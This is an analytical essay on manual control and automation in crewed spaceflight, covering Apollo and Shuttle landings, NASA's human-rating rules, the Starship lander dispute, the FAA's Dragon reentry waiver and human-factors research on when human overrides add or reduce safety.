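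Even tilting the lander went through software. The commander used the hand controller to set a rate of rotation, the computer worked out which small thrusters to fire, and when he let go, the computer held the new attitude. This arrangement is central to Mindell's *Digital Apollo*, a history of the astronauts and their computers that treats the landings as neither a triumph of pilots over machines nor the reverse. Mindell's sources for the landing's design include a 1966 MIT report with "A Manually Retargeted Automatic Descent" in its title. *Human Lunar Landing Experience On Project Apollo* (Eppler, 2019) found that people working on new lunar landers held contradictory beliefs about the old ones, including that the crew did all the flying and that the crew did none of it. Eppler lists the two astronauts among the lander's main systems, along with the engine and the radar.

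The commanders who landed on the Moon overrode one computer program by selecting another, so nobody has landed there under manual control in the strict sense of bypassing the automation.

### Six landings and no automatic ones

On 20 July 1969, Apollo 11's lunar module was heading for a point about six kilometres beyond its target. It had begun its descent lower and faster than planned. Ragsdale traces most of the error to Armstrong's tests of the controls after undocking. Small thruster firings changed the craft's speed while the program that measured acceleration was not running, so the computer did not account for the change. Ragsdale thinks the other suggested causes, uneven lunar gravity and leftover air in the docking tunnel, had too small an effect. If Ragsdale is right, the crew's use of manual control helped create the situation from which Armstrong later had to rescue them.

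Alarms from an overloaded computer then distracted the crew during the approach but did not affect the automatic guidance. At about 300 metres, Armstrong saw that the craft was approaching a steep-walled crater surrounded by car-sized boulders. At about 210 metres he switched to attitude hold and brought the craft more upright to fly across the crater. At about 120 metres he clicked the descent switch and entered P66. He almost levelled off twice, at about 90 and 24 metres, and touched down gently with a slight drift. The engine had about 40 seconds of propellant left, and the rules would have required an abort in another 20 seconds.

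Ragsdale concludes that Apollo 11 would probably have crashed if it had stayed in P65, because the computer was wrong about its position. But the position error would not have caused a crash directly, since the radar had corrected the craft's speed and P65 could have lowered it slowly to the surface. The danger was that the craft might land on boulders, which the computer could not detect. A person had to choose the landing site, but didn't necessarily have to fly there. If Armstrong had found a clear spot in time, he could have moved the target in P64 and let P65 finish the landing. Flying by hand also used propellant that the crew could hardly spare.

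The other five commanders had better information. NASA gave the Apollo 12 crew a way to correct the computer's estimate of their position along the flight path, and when the craft pitched upright, Pete Conrad saw the target crater directly ahead. None of the later landings had a large navigation error. Conrad, Alan Shepard, David Scott, John Young and Eugene Cernan still chose P66, usually at around 150 metres. On Apollo 12, the engine raised so much dust that Conrad could barely see the ground at the end and relied partly on instruments. P65 might have been useful then because it could cancel sideways motion. Conrad almost backed into a crater, and later crews trained for landing on slopes.

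Six successes in six attempts are good evidence that trained commanders could land with P66, but weaker evidence of how often such landings would have failed over a longer programme. A method that failed 40% of the time would still produce six successes in a row about once in 20 tries. The landings provide no evidence about P65, because no crew used it. The nearest comparison is Surveyor, NASA's series of uncrewed landers. Of the seven launched, five landed automatically, and Eppler attributes the loss of the other two to probable propulsion trouble. But the Surveyors were much lighter, and they landed without checking for boulders, so their success depended partly on luck.

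NASA eventually deleted P65 and P67 from the computer because nobody used them and other software needed the space. By then P66 had *heritage*, the standing a design or procedure gains by flying successfully, and P65 had no chance to gain any. The dispute over SpaceX's Starship lander has since revived the question of what a crew should be able to do in the last moments of a lunar landing.

### The Space Shuttle's unused automatic landing

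The Shuttle returned as a glider and had only one chance to land because it had no engine power to go around. Its computers could fly it to the runway using radio beams from the ground. The crew could instead fly by control stick steering, in which they used the stick to set how fast the computers rotated the craft.

On the first flight, in April 1981, NASA planned to leave re-entry to the computers until the Shuttle had slowed below the speed of sound. At about 20 times the speed of sound, the craft rolled from one side to the other as planned, and its yaw thrusters began to make it swing back and forth. According to Ragsdale, John Young switched to control stick steering to stop the swinging, flew the later rolls by hand as well, and let the computers fly in between. Joe Engle, a former X-15 pilot, flew the whole of the second re-entry by hand, the only time anyone did so. There were good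 reasons to want a pilot on these first flights, because the Shuttle had never been through re-entry before and its software had not handled the craft's behaviour well.

NASA tested the Shuttle's automatic landing on its third flight, STS-3, on 30 March 1982. The computers flew the approach down to about 38 metres, where Jack Lousma took over for the touchdown, as planned. The Shuttle landed safely, but it went into what Ragsdale calls a severe pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive slightly too late. The nose is already moving back when the pilot pushes it, so it overshoots and the pilot has to correct the other way. A pilot who has been flying for several minutes has a feel for the delay, but Lousma had to get that feel just above the ground.

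The oscillation on STS-3 began after the pilot took over. The flight is sometimes taken as evidence against automatic landing, but it is better evidence against changing control at the last moment. The sensible alternatives are to let the computers fly until the wheels stop or to have the pilot take over early enough to adjust. NASA chose early takeover, and for the rest of the programme commanders took manual control at subsonic speed, as they lined up for the runway.

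NASA reconsidered automatic landing when it began planning longer Shuttle flights, because weeks of weightlessness might dull the pilots' skills. It scheduled a complete automatic landing for STS-53 in 1992, then cancelled the test before launch. Two of the Shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster before landing. Crews landed the other 133 without ever using the automatic system for a touchdown, and never lost a Shuttle on the runway. Given that record, a manager had little to gain from approving the first automatic landing and much to lose if it went wrong.

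The Shuttle's computers could not land it without a crew, because only the crew could lower the landing gear. This prevented a computer from lowering the gear by mistake in orbit. The gear could not be raised again in flight, and the openings left in the heat shield would have destroyed the Shuttle during reentry.

NASA changed that after Columbia broke up during re-entry in 2003, killing its crew. If inspectors found similar damage on a later flight, the astronauts could shelter aboard the International Space Station. From 2006, Shuttles carried a cable about 8.5 metres long that the crew could connect between the onboard electronics and the cockpit switches before leaving. Controllers on the ground could then have lowered the landing gear and landed the damaged Shuttle empty. NASA was prepared to rely on the automatic landing with no crew aboard, but never had to.

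The Soviet Union had already landed a shuttle with nobody aboard. On 15 November 1988 Buran, which looked much like the American Shuttle, orbited the Earth twice and landed itself in a strong crosswind, close to the centre of the runway. During the descent its software turned it across the line of the runway to lose energy, which controllers had not expected. One flight could not establish that Buran was safe, but test pilots had earlier flown a jet-powered copy about two dozen times and let the automatic system make more than a dozen of the landings while they sat ready to take over. NASA never tested its own automatic landing system as thoroughly in a Shuttle. Buran did not fly again, so it never carried a crew into space.

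## What manual control do the rules require, and on what grounds?

NASA flies crews only on spacecraft that have passed human rating, which requires, among other things, that the crew can take over the flying. The technical requirements are in NASA-STD-8719.29, which NASA approved on 12 December 2023, but it copied them unchanged from an earlier directive. It left many of its experts' comments for a later revision that will take account of its Moon plans and newer partnerships with companies. The issued file still has draft markings, but two entries in NASA's software engineering handbook, *HR-42* and *HR-51*, give the central requirements in the same words and label them as the baseline.

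### Control, override and manual flying

Requirement 4.4.1 covers general control of the craft. The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the craft and its subsystems wherever this is necessary to carry out the mission or would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort. A catastrophic event is one that kills or permanently disables someone aboard, or destroys a major part of the craft in a way that could do so.

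The requirement does not give astronauts manual control of every component. NASA notes that a crew member probably could not work the individual valves that feed propellant to an engine, but could use a throttle that moves several valves at once. Designers also have to consider whether a person could react in time.

Under Requirement 4.4.2, the crew must be able to override the software that makes the largest decisions, such as starting an abort or switching the craft from one mode of flight to another, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. The exception matters because a change of control can itself be dangerous, as Jack Lousma found when he took over the Shuttle just above the runway on STS-3. If a craft would crash before a person could get a feel for it, its designers do not have to provide the override at that moment.

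Under Requirement 4.5.1, the strictest, the crew must be able to control the craft's flight path and attitude manually, whether or not anyone has shown that this would prevent a catastrophe. The only formal exception is the climb through the atmosphere after launch from Earth, roughly the first 30 kilometres, if engineers have determined that the limits on the rocket's structure and heating cancel out the benefits of manual control. A rocket that strays from its planned path there can break up, so a pilot could only follow the same guidance as the computer. NASA adds that the requirement does not apply when there is nothing to steer, such as when a capsule hangs under passive parachutes.

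The rules define manual control in terms of two layers of software. Guidance works out where the craft should go, and the flight control system turns that into movements of the engines and thrusters. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass guidance and give the flight control system their own commands, which must be able to produce any flight path the system can fly. "Limiting the crew to choices presented by the automated guidance function" does not meet this requirement. NASA considers the most robust solution to be an independent flight control system, which would let the crew bypass failures in both layers.

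A screen that let the crew pick one of three landing sites would therefore fail the requirement, even if all three were excellent. Apollo's P66 program would probably meet the minimum, because the commander controlled the lander's tilt while the computer fired the thrusters. Moving the landing target in the P64 program probably would not meet it, because the computer still flew the lander there.

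The craft must handle well too. Test pilots rate handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Requirement 4.5.2 requires a rating of 3 or better when nothing has failed, which is the accepted standard for military aircraft in most situations. The crew must also have the displays, video, instruments or windows they need to know what the craft is doing.

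### Protection from the crew's mistakes

The same standard requires automation where people are too slow to react. During launch, the spacecraft must monitor the rocket and automatically start an abort when it detects an impending catastrophic failure. The crew and ground control must each be able to start an abort too, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system. If safety officers on the ground send the command to destroy a stray rocket, the abort must begin automatically, in time for the capsule to escape.

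NASA also expects people to make mistakes. The craft must survive at least one inadvertent action by any operator, aboard or in a control centre, without a catastrophe, even after any single system failure. Engineers must check this with a human error analysis, working through what people will do during the mission and what could happen if they do it wrong.

This protects a crew against a bumped switch or an accidental command. It may not protect them against a false intervention, in which an astronaut deliberately takes over because working software seems to have failed. Designers can ask the astronaut to confirm the takeover, but an astronaut who wrongly believes the software has failed will confirm it. The minimum form of manual control also allows any path the craft is capable of flying, including one that hits the ground.

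### NASA's reasons

The standard briefly justifies manual flying by calling the ability to control the flight path "a fundamental element of crew survival". It justifies the crew's control of the craft in general on the grounds that people improve the system's performance in many scenarios. It gives no figures for either claim and does not estimate how often a takeover would make matters worse.

NASA makes a stronger case for manual control when it discusses software. It acknowledges that with complex software "it is very difficult to definitively prove the absence of hazardous behavior", so the craft needs a way to limit the harm if the software does something dangerous. Identical backups may not help, because a situation the designers did not foresee can make every copy fail in the same way. A backup that works differently has a better chance, and a person flying through a separate control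 path is about as different from the guidance software as a backup can be.

But this is an argument for a different kind of backup, which doesn't have to be a person. The Shuttle carried a fifth computer with separately written flight software for this reason. To justify manual control, NASA must also argue that people handle unforeseen situations better than a second program would, and that they can do so in the time available. That is plausible for a fault that develops slowly in orbit, but less certain for the last seconds of a landing.

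NASA also limits the calculated probability of losing a crew, but meeting those limits does not excuse a company from providing manual control. This is reasonable because the calculations rest on assumptions, and NASA warns that they cannot by themselves establish that a system is safe. The drawback is that a company can't satisfy 4.5.1 by proving that a manual system would make the craft more dangerous. It has to ask for a *waiver*, formal permission not to meet the requirement. Elsewhere in the standard, NASA accepts that extra backups can reduce overall safety by adding complexity and using up mass and power.

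### The dispute over Starship

NASA hired SpaceX in 2021 and Blue Origin in 2023 to build landers for Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon. In March 2026 NASA's Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency, published a report on the two contracts, IG-26-004. Tribou's *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety* reports that the auditors found NASA and SpaceX disagreed on whether the company was "meeting the intent" of the manual control requirement. Blue Origin had not yet made its main decisions about manual control.

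The auditors were worried about timing. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes their finding that NASA's tracking of the issue showed "a worsening trend". The next milestone was the critical design review, at which engineers settle the detailed design before building the final craft. The auditors wrote that without an agreement by then, the review "may lock in automation as the only available landing method", or SpaceX might have to make large changes late. They thought this made SpaceX more likely to request a waiver to stay on schedule.

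A lack of time to redesign the cockpit would be a poor reason to grant a waiver, because it has no bearing on whether the crew would be safer without manual control. A waiver could be sensible if tests showed that the automatic landing was safer without a manual alternative. The schedule was already under strain. The Journal of Space Commerce reports that by autumn 2025 SpaceX had privately told NASA that its lander could not carry a crew to the surface in June 2027, NASA's target at the time.

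The auditors described the requirement as covering "all phases of flight", which is slightly broader than 4.5.1. The exception in 4.5.1 for early ascent is irrelevant to SpaceX's lander, which will leave Earth with nobody aboard, and there is no exception for a descent to the Moon.

The landing area supports arguments both for and against manual control. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports that the Moon's south pole has slopes of up to 20 degrees, while NASA limits the lander's tilt to 8 degrees. The auditors saw a risk of Starship tipping over. A crew might notice a hazard that the software had missed. But an 8-degree slope is hard to judge by eye, particularly under the low polar Sun, and Starship's crew will be more than 35 metres above its base. They will probably depend on cameras and sensors that the software can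 also use.

History supports manual control less strongly than some critics of Starship suggest. *The Mars Tax*, an opinion piece in The Space Review that argues for a simpler lander, states that backup manual controls had to be engaged on all six Apollo landings. But most of those commanders chose to fly by hand and had no large navigation error to correct.

### What SpaceX might argue

SpaceX has said little in public about the controls. According to Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026), NASA and both companies had said little about the landers before the audit. *NASA's Human Landing System*, a 2026 NASA presentation by Creech, the manager of the lander programme, lists "crew-in-the-loop testing" under SpaceX's progress, so people are at least taking part in its tests. The disagreement over "intent" suggests that SpaceX thinks it offers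 enough control and NASA disagrees, but the details are not public.

The company's best argument is probably the calculated risk. NASA's limit for the first landings is a 1 in 40 chance of losing the crew during lunar operations, and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. According to New Space Economy, a website that summarised the audit, current estimates put Starship within both limits. The auditors replied that the early Apollo and Shuttle flights were more dangerous than NASA had believed at the time. The risk estimate for a craft that has never landed on the Moon could also be too low. If an unknown software flaw is the reason, a manual backup would be most useful in the situations where the estimate is least reliable.

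SpaceX can also point to Dragon, its crewed capsule. During the design, SpaceX wanted touchscreens that gave astronauts only a few flight commands, while NASA wanted something like the joysticks of earlier spacecraft. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut then working for SpaceX, helped negotiate a compromise that let astronauts fly the capsule by hand through the touchscreens, according to a news account in the blog post *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (The Silicon Graybeard, 2026).

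NASA still gave Dragon a waiver from the manual control requirement. The waiver cannot have removed manual control entirely, because Hurley and Behnken flew the capsule by hand on its first crewed flight. It may have covered certain phases of flight, or the gap between the control the touchscreens allow and the control over "any flight path" that 4.5.1 requires. Whether Dragon is a precedent for an automatic landing on the Moon depends largely on which of these the waiver covered.

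The Inspector General considers the Dragon waiver a weak precedent. SpaceX had flown the cargo version of Dragon for years before launching a crew in the capsule, but the auditors noted that Starship would not have the same "proven flight heritage" on its crewed lunar missions. The distinction is fair, though Dragon's heritage was less complete than it sounds, because the first cargo capsules stopped near the station and astronauts caught them with a robotic arm instead of letting them dock. The auditors recommended that NASA review the waiver for lessons it could apply to the lunar landers, and NASA agreed.

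### Practice for the software but not for the crew

Starship's test programme will favour automation whatever the two sides decide. SpaceX must land a Starship on the Moon with nobody aboard before astronauts land in one, so software will have to fly it. If that landing succeeds, only the automatic system will have any record of landing Starship on the Moon, which is the reverse of what happened on Apollo.

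Astronauts may also have few opportunities to practise manual control. Artemis III, which NASA has turned into a docking test in Earth orbit, could have let a crew try Starship's controls, but jatan.space's *Artemis III, test like you won’t fly?* reported in mid-2026 that the astronauts would not enter Starship after docking. The Space Review recounts a 2025 warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that Starship's delays could leave crews without enough time or facilities to train on the lander's controls. If the crew know the controls only from simulators, NASA should expect less from manual control than it got from the Apollo commanders, who had trained intensively to land by hand. That is a reason to give the crew more practice and not to treat the controls alone as a safeguard.

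The disagreement was still open in May 2026, when NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* described it in the present tense. By then, SpaceX's design review had moved to August. Neither NASA nor SpaceX appears to have announced a settlement since.

CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported in October that NASA would not choose between the two landers until testing made the choice obvious, which gives NASA some leverage over SpaceX. Greenwood's *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (2026) reported that on 14 November a Starship returned after 14 orbits of the Earth and SpaceX caught it with the arms of its launch tower. The flight is evidence that the software can guide the craft precisely, but reaching a prepared tower in Texas is much easier than landing on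 an unprepared slope on the Moon. SpaceX has also yet to demonstrate the refuelling in orbit that any lunar trip depends on.

### When a human command would have made reentry riskier

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and reentries to protect people on the ground. In 2010 one of its rules required a human command before a spacecraft could return from orbit, so that an operator could first check the craft for faults. Before Dragon's first flight, an uncrewed test, SpaceX asked the FAA to let the capsule return without a command if it lost contact with the ground. The agency explained its reasoning in *Waiver of Autonomous Reentry Restriction for a Reentry Vehicle* (2010).

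SpaceX at first thought it didn't need permission, because it read the rule as banning autonomous reentry only when everything was normal, and it planned to use the capability only when something had gone wrong. The FAA replied that it had written the rule to make sure a human could control the decision.

In normal operation, controllers would check Dragon's condition by radio, then send a command allowing it to return. The capsule would wait until it reached the right point in its orbit, fire its engines and come down in the Pacific. Dragon also ran its own check of much the same things, chiefly whether it had enough power and propellant. If controllers were worried, they could forbid reentry. SpaceX wanted a healthy Dragon to return by itself if it received nothing from the ground, but the rule required it to stay in orbit.

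Thin air gradually slows a capsule in low orbit until it falls, and nobody can choose where it comes down. The FAA therefore compared the risk of leaving Dragon in orbit with the risk of letting it try to return. It measured both in expected casualties, the average number of people each event would kill or seriously injure if it happened many times. In both cases it assumed that the parachutes failed and the capsule hit the ground with propellant still aboard and exploded.

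For a random fall, the FAA divided the Earth into bands of latitude. It took the chance of Dragon landing in each band to be the share of time the capsule spent above it, and combined this with the number of people living there and how well their buildings would shelter them. In simplified form, the expected casualties are

E = A × Σ pᵢdᵢ

where pᵢ is the chance of falling in band i, dᵢ is the number of people per square kilometre there, and A is the area in which the impact would hurt someone, after allowing for shelter. The result was about 0.023, or roughly one casualty for every 43 such falls.

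For the autonomous attempt, the FAA assumed that the engine burn would fail and was equally likely to do so at any moment. If it failed in the first two-thirds of the burn, Dragon would still be going fast enough to stay in orbit, which would lead to the same random fall. If it failed in the last third, Dragon would come down somewhere along a line from the Atlantic to the Pacific that crossed the United States and northern Mexico.

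| When the burn fails | Probability | Expected casualties if it fails then | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two-thirds: random fall later | 2/3 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Last third: fall along the line | 1/3 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.019 |

The FAA put the reduction in risk at 20%, though its published figures, which are rounded, give about 14 to 17%, depending on which one is used as the baseline. A failure in the first two-thirds of the burn leaves people no worse off than if Dragon had never attempted it. All the benefit comes from the last third, because a fall along that line would endanger fewer people than a random one. If the line had crossed more densely populated country, the attempt could have increased the risk.

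This was also a very pessimistic test of autonomy, because the FAA assumed that the burn was certain to fail. If it worked, Dragon would come down about 780 kilometres from the coast, where there is almost nobody to hurt. If the burn failed one time in ten, the expected casualties would be about 0.0019, a twelfth of the figure for leaving the capsule in orbit. The assumption that Dragon would hit the ground full of propellant was also pessimistic, because the capsule was designed to vent its remaining fuel if it calculated that it would miss its landing site.

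These figures all assume that several things have already gone wrong, so none of them is the overall risk of a Dragon flight. In a companion notice, the FAA put the risk of Dragon's planned reentry at 0.000028 expected casualties.

The agency granted the waiver on 30 November 2010, but only for a healthy capsule that had lost all contact. If controllers could still reach Dragon, they could still stop it. Dragon flew on 8 December and landed in the Pacific without needing the waiver.

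The case shows that a rule requiring a human decision can add risk if nobody can make the decision in time. It is weaker evidence about Starship, whose crew will be aboard and won't need a radio link to act. However, the FAA compared what would happen with and without the human command, a comparison that NASA's standard does not require for manual control.

The FAA has since replaced the regulations that contained the rule with Part 450, which took effect in March 2021 and relies more on calculated risk and less on prescribed methods. It limits expected casualties among the public to 0.0001 for each reentry. Part 450 does not protect crews as NASA's standard does, and a ban on most FAA rules intended to protect the people aboard runs until 2028, after Congress extended it in 2024. NASA's manual control requirement applies only to missions on which the agency is responsible for the crew's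 safety, so a company flying its own customers does not have to meet it.

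## When can a human override add safety?

For Dragon's reentry, the FAA compared what would happen with and without a human command. Engineers can make the same comparison for any override, using four probabilities:

- *p*, the chance that the automation is heading for a loss
- *d*, the chance that the human corrects it in time if it is
- *f*, the chance of a false intervention if the automation is working correctly
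- *h*, the chance that a false intervention causes a loss

Without an override, the chance of losing the craft is *p*. An override changes this in three ways. The human corrects some of the failures, which leaves a risk of *p*(1 − *d*). The human also interferes with some working automation, which adds (1 − *p*)*fh*. Finally, the equipment may add a risk of its own, *e*, if for example a hand controller short-circuits and fires a thruster. The override makes the flight safer only if

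*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*fh* + *e* < *p*

which simplifies to

*pd* > (1 − *p*)*fh* + *e*

The left side is the losses that the override prevents, and the right side is the losses that it causes.

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) give a more general test for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The test considers how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how common failures are, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The inequality above counts only losses, so it ignores an unnecessary abort that ends a mission but brings the crew home safely, even though that would matter a great deal to the people who paid for the mission.

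### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.02, *h* = 0.05 and the equipment adds no risk. The human then rescues half of the failing flights and interferes needlessly with one working flight in 50, and one in 20 of those needless interventions destroys the craft. The override saves as many craft as it destroys when *p*/(1 − *p*) = *fh*/*d* = 0.002, or when *p* is about 1 in 500. The table applies these invented numbers to 100,000 flights.

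| Chance that the automation is heading for a loss | Losses without an override | Failures the human doesn't correct | Losses from false interventions | Losses with an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 99 | 599 |
| 1 in 500 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50 | 25 | 100 | 125 |

The human is equally skilled in every row. With the least reliable automation, the override prevents about 400 losses overall. With the most reliable, it causes 75 more losses than it prevents, because the human has few failures left to correct but can still interfere with working automation on almost every flight. P1 could therefore be right that taking back control "doesn't really offer anything" for the safety of a well-tested satellite, even if it would make a new capsule safer.

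The break-even point also depends on the other numbers. If the override equipment destroyed one craft in 1,000, the override would be worth having only if *p* were above 1 in 250. If the human could correct just 5% of failures, as might happen in the last seconds of a landing, *p* would have to be above about 1 in 50. An override that only halts a capsule far from the space station should have a much lower *h* than one that fires its thrusters beside the docking port, so designers can offer different overrides at different points in a flight.

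They can't choose *d* and *f* independently, though, because a person who takes over at the first odd reading will catch more failures but also interfere more often. Suppose that taking over would save half of the failing flights and destroy one in 20 of the working ones. Let *q* be the chance that the automation is failing, given what the crew can see. The crew should take over when 0.5*q* > 0.05(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 1 in 11. At that threshold, ten out of eleven takeovers would be false interventions, and the crew would still be right to make them.

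### Why people fail to correct a failure

MITRE's *Lessons Lost* cites a 1976 analysis that divides a person's response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. The person has to succeed at all three, so *d* is the product of three probabilities. Someone with an 80% chance of succeeding at each step would correct about half of the failures.

People often have too little time to take over from a machine safely. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants where automation runs the process and a person handles emergencies. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that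 develop within seconds and without warning, and that engineers should provide one whatever it cost. If they couldn't, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they shouldn't build the plant.

When failures develop more slowly, people can gain time by practising their first responses in a realistic simulator until they no longer have to think about them. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. A satellite does roughly this when it enters safe mode, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent.

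A person may also have the same faulty data as the machine. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. In one test, they secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and made every airspeed indicator in the cockpit wrong. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 diagnosed the problem. But 15 of the 16 also followed the false airspeed until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

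NASA's argument that a person is a good backup because people work so differently from software is weaker if both depend on the same sensor. Armstrong's window gave him information that the Apollo 11 computer lacked. A crew who see the ground only through the lander's own cameras and sensors have less independent information.

Attention is another problem. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

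In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. They were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it changed every ten minutes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, found complacency among experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice could not overcome it. In a study by Casner and colleagues, pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying by hand without computer guidance.

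Results from cars are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that only some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when automation was helping. Lapses in vigilance should also be less of a problem in a lunar landing than in monitoring a spacecraft for months, because a landing takes well under half an hour and the crew has every reason to watch.

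Finally, people lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge explained that an experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct back. The unpractised operator then can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was wrong. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and they need more skill than normal.

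Casner and colleagues found that pilots' thinking skills had declined more than their manual flying skills. The pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. But when they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. All had once trained to navigate this way, but none still practised it. Astronauts who regularly practise steering a capsule could similarly be poor at working out why its software is malfunctioning.

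Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training. Simulators help only up to a point, because nobody can program in an unforeseen fault. Bainbridge therefore wanted operators to learn general problem-solving strategies, and found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

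Designers make mistakes too, and a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves a person to do whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. For these reasons, Bainbridge did not argue for removing people. But *Ironies of Automation* is mainly an argument, supported by other people's experiments, and gives no value of *d* that a spacecraft designer could use.

### What leads people to interfere

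There is less research on *f*. The most relevant result comes from another test by Casner and colleagues, in which only the pilot's own altimeter was wrong. The cockpit had other working altimeters and a display of the computer's steering commands. Twelve of the 16 pilots disregarded the computer's guidance and followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. All five who didn't check the other altimeters made this mistake.

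These pilots were close to making a false intervention, because they rejected good guidance on the basis of one faulty altimeter. The result can't serve as an estimate of *f*, since the researchers broke the altimeter deliberately and such faults are rare in flight. But it shows that a single faulty display can mislead most of a group of experienced pilots, so designers should make cross-checking easy.

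A tool's design may also affect whether people trust it. In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski had 31 people use software to schedule an astronaut's working day. Participants who found the software more efficient and dependable also trusted it more, while their general tendency to trust made no detectable difference. The software worked consistently throughout, so the experiment could not test whether people would wrongly overrule it. If ease of use does affect trust, crews could distrust reliable software because it is awkward to use, or trust unreliable software because it is easy to use.

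### Does better automation make people worse backups?

If people pay less attention to reliable machines and get less practice at taking over from them, *d* falls as *p* falls. In the invented example, if the automation improved from one failure in 100 flights to one in 500, an override would prevent 100 losses per 100,000 flights instead of 500. If *d* also fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the override would prevent only 50 losses, while false interventions would still cause about 100.

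A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments supports this pattern. In each experiment, people did a task with different amounts of automation. The meta-analysis ranked these conditions from least to most automated and measured how closely performance followed the ranking, on a scale from +1 (performance always rises with more automation) to −1 (it always falls).

| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with more automation |
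|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down and people took over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | −0.29 |

NASA teaches its engineers this trade-off as the "lumberjack" effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The trade-off looked strongest when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing the action for them. Six experiments included this change, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown. In those two, the correlation between the degree of automation and that performance was −0.90.

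One of the 18 experiments involved a space task. In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, Li, Wickens and colleagues tested people controlling a simulated robotic arm. More automation improved their routine performance and reduced their workload, but made them less aware of what was happening.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the trade-off. In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave too unpredictably for researchers to forecast performance from experiments.

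Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defended the meta-analysis, which several of them had written. They objected that the automation in the nuclear study never failed, because a valve stuck open but the software that guided the operators kept working. They also thought that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference, and noted that the operators' own ratings fit the trade-off. But they conceded that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex workplaces, and said the question was still open.

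The objection about the valve is convincing, and it suggests that designers should use two values of *d*, one for hardware faults and one for software failures. Good automation may help a crew diagnose a stuck thruster while the software is healthy, but the crew lose that help if the software fails. An override mainly protects against software failures, for which *d* may well be lower.

### When people have the last word

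*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyses 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people and AI working separately with the two working together. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a human made the final decision, which somewhat resembles an override.

On average, humans and AI working together did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A standard deviation is a unit based on how much individual results vary. When the humans were better than the AI, the two together did 0.46 better than the humans alone. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

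Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that shows both results. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

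The pattern has persisted with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier study. Combinations of humans and AI were 0.53 better than humans alone but 0.35 worse than the better of humans or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only a small sample of the agents' work by hand.

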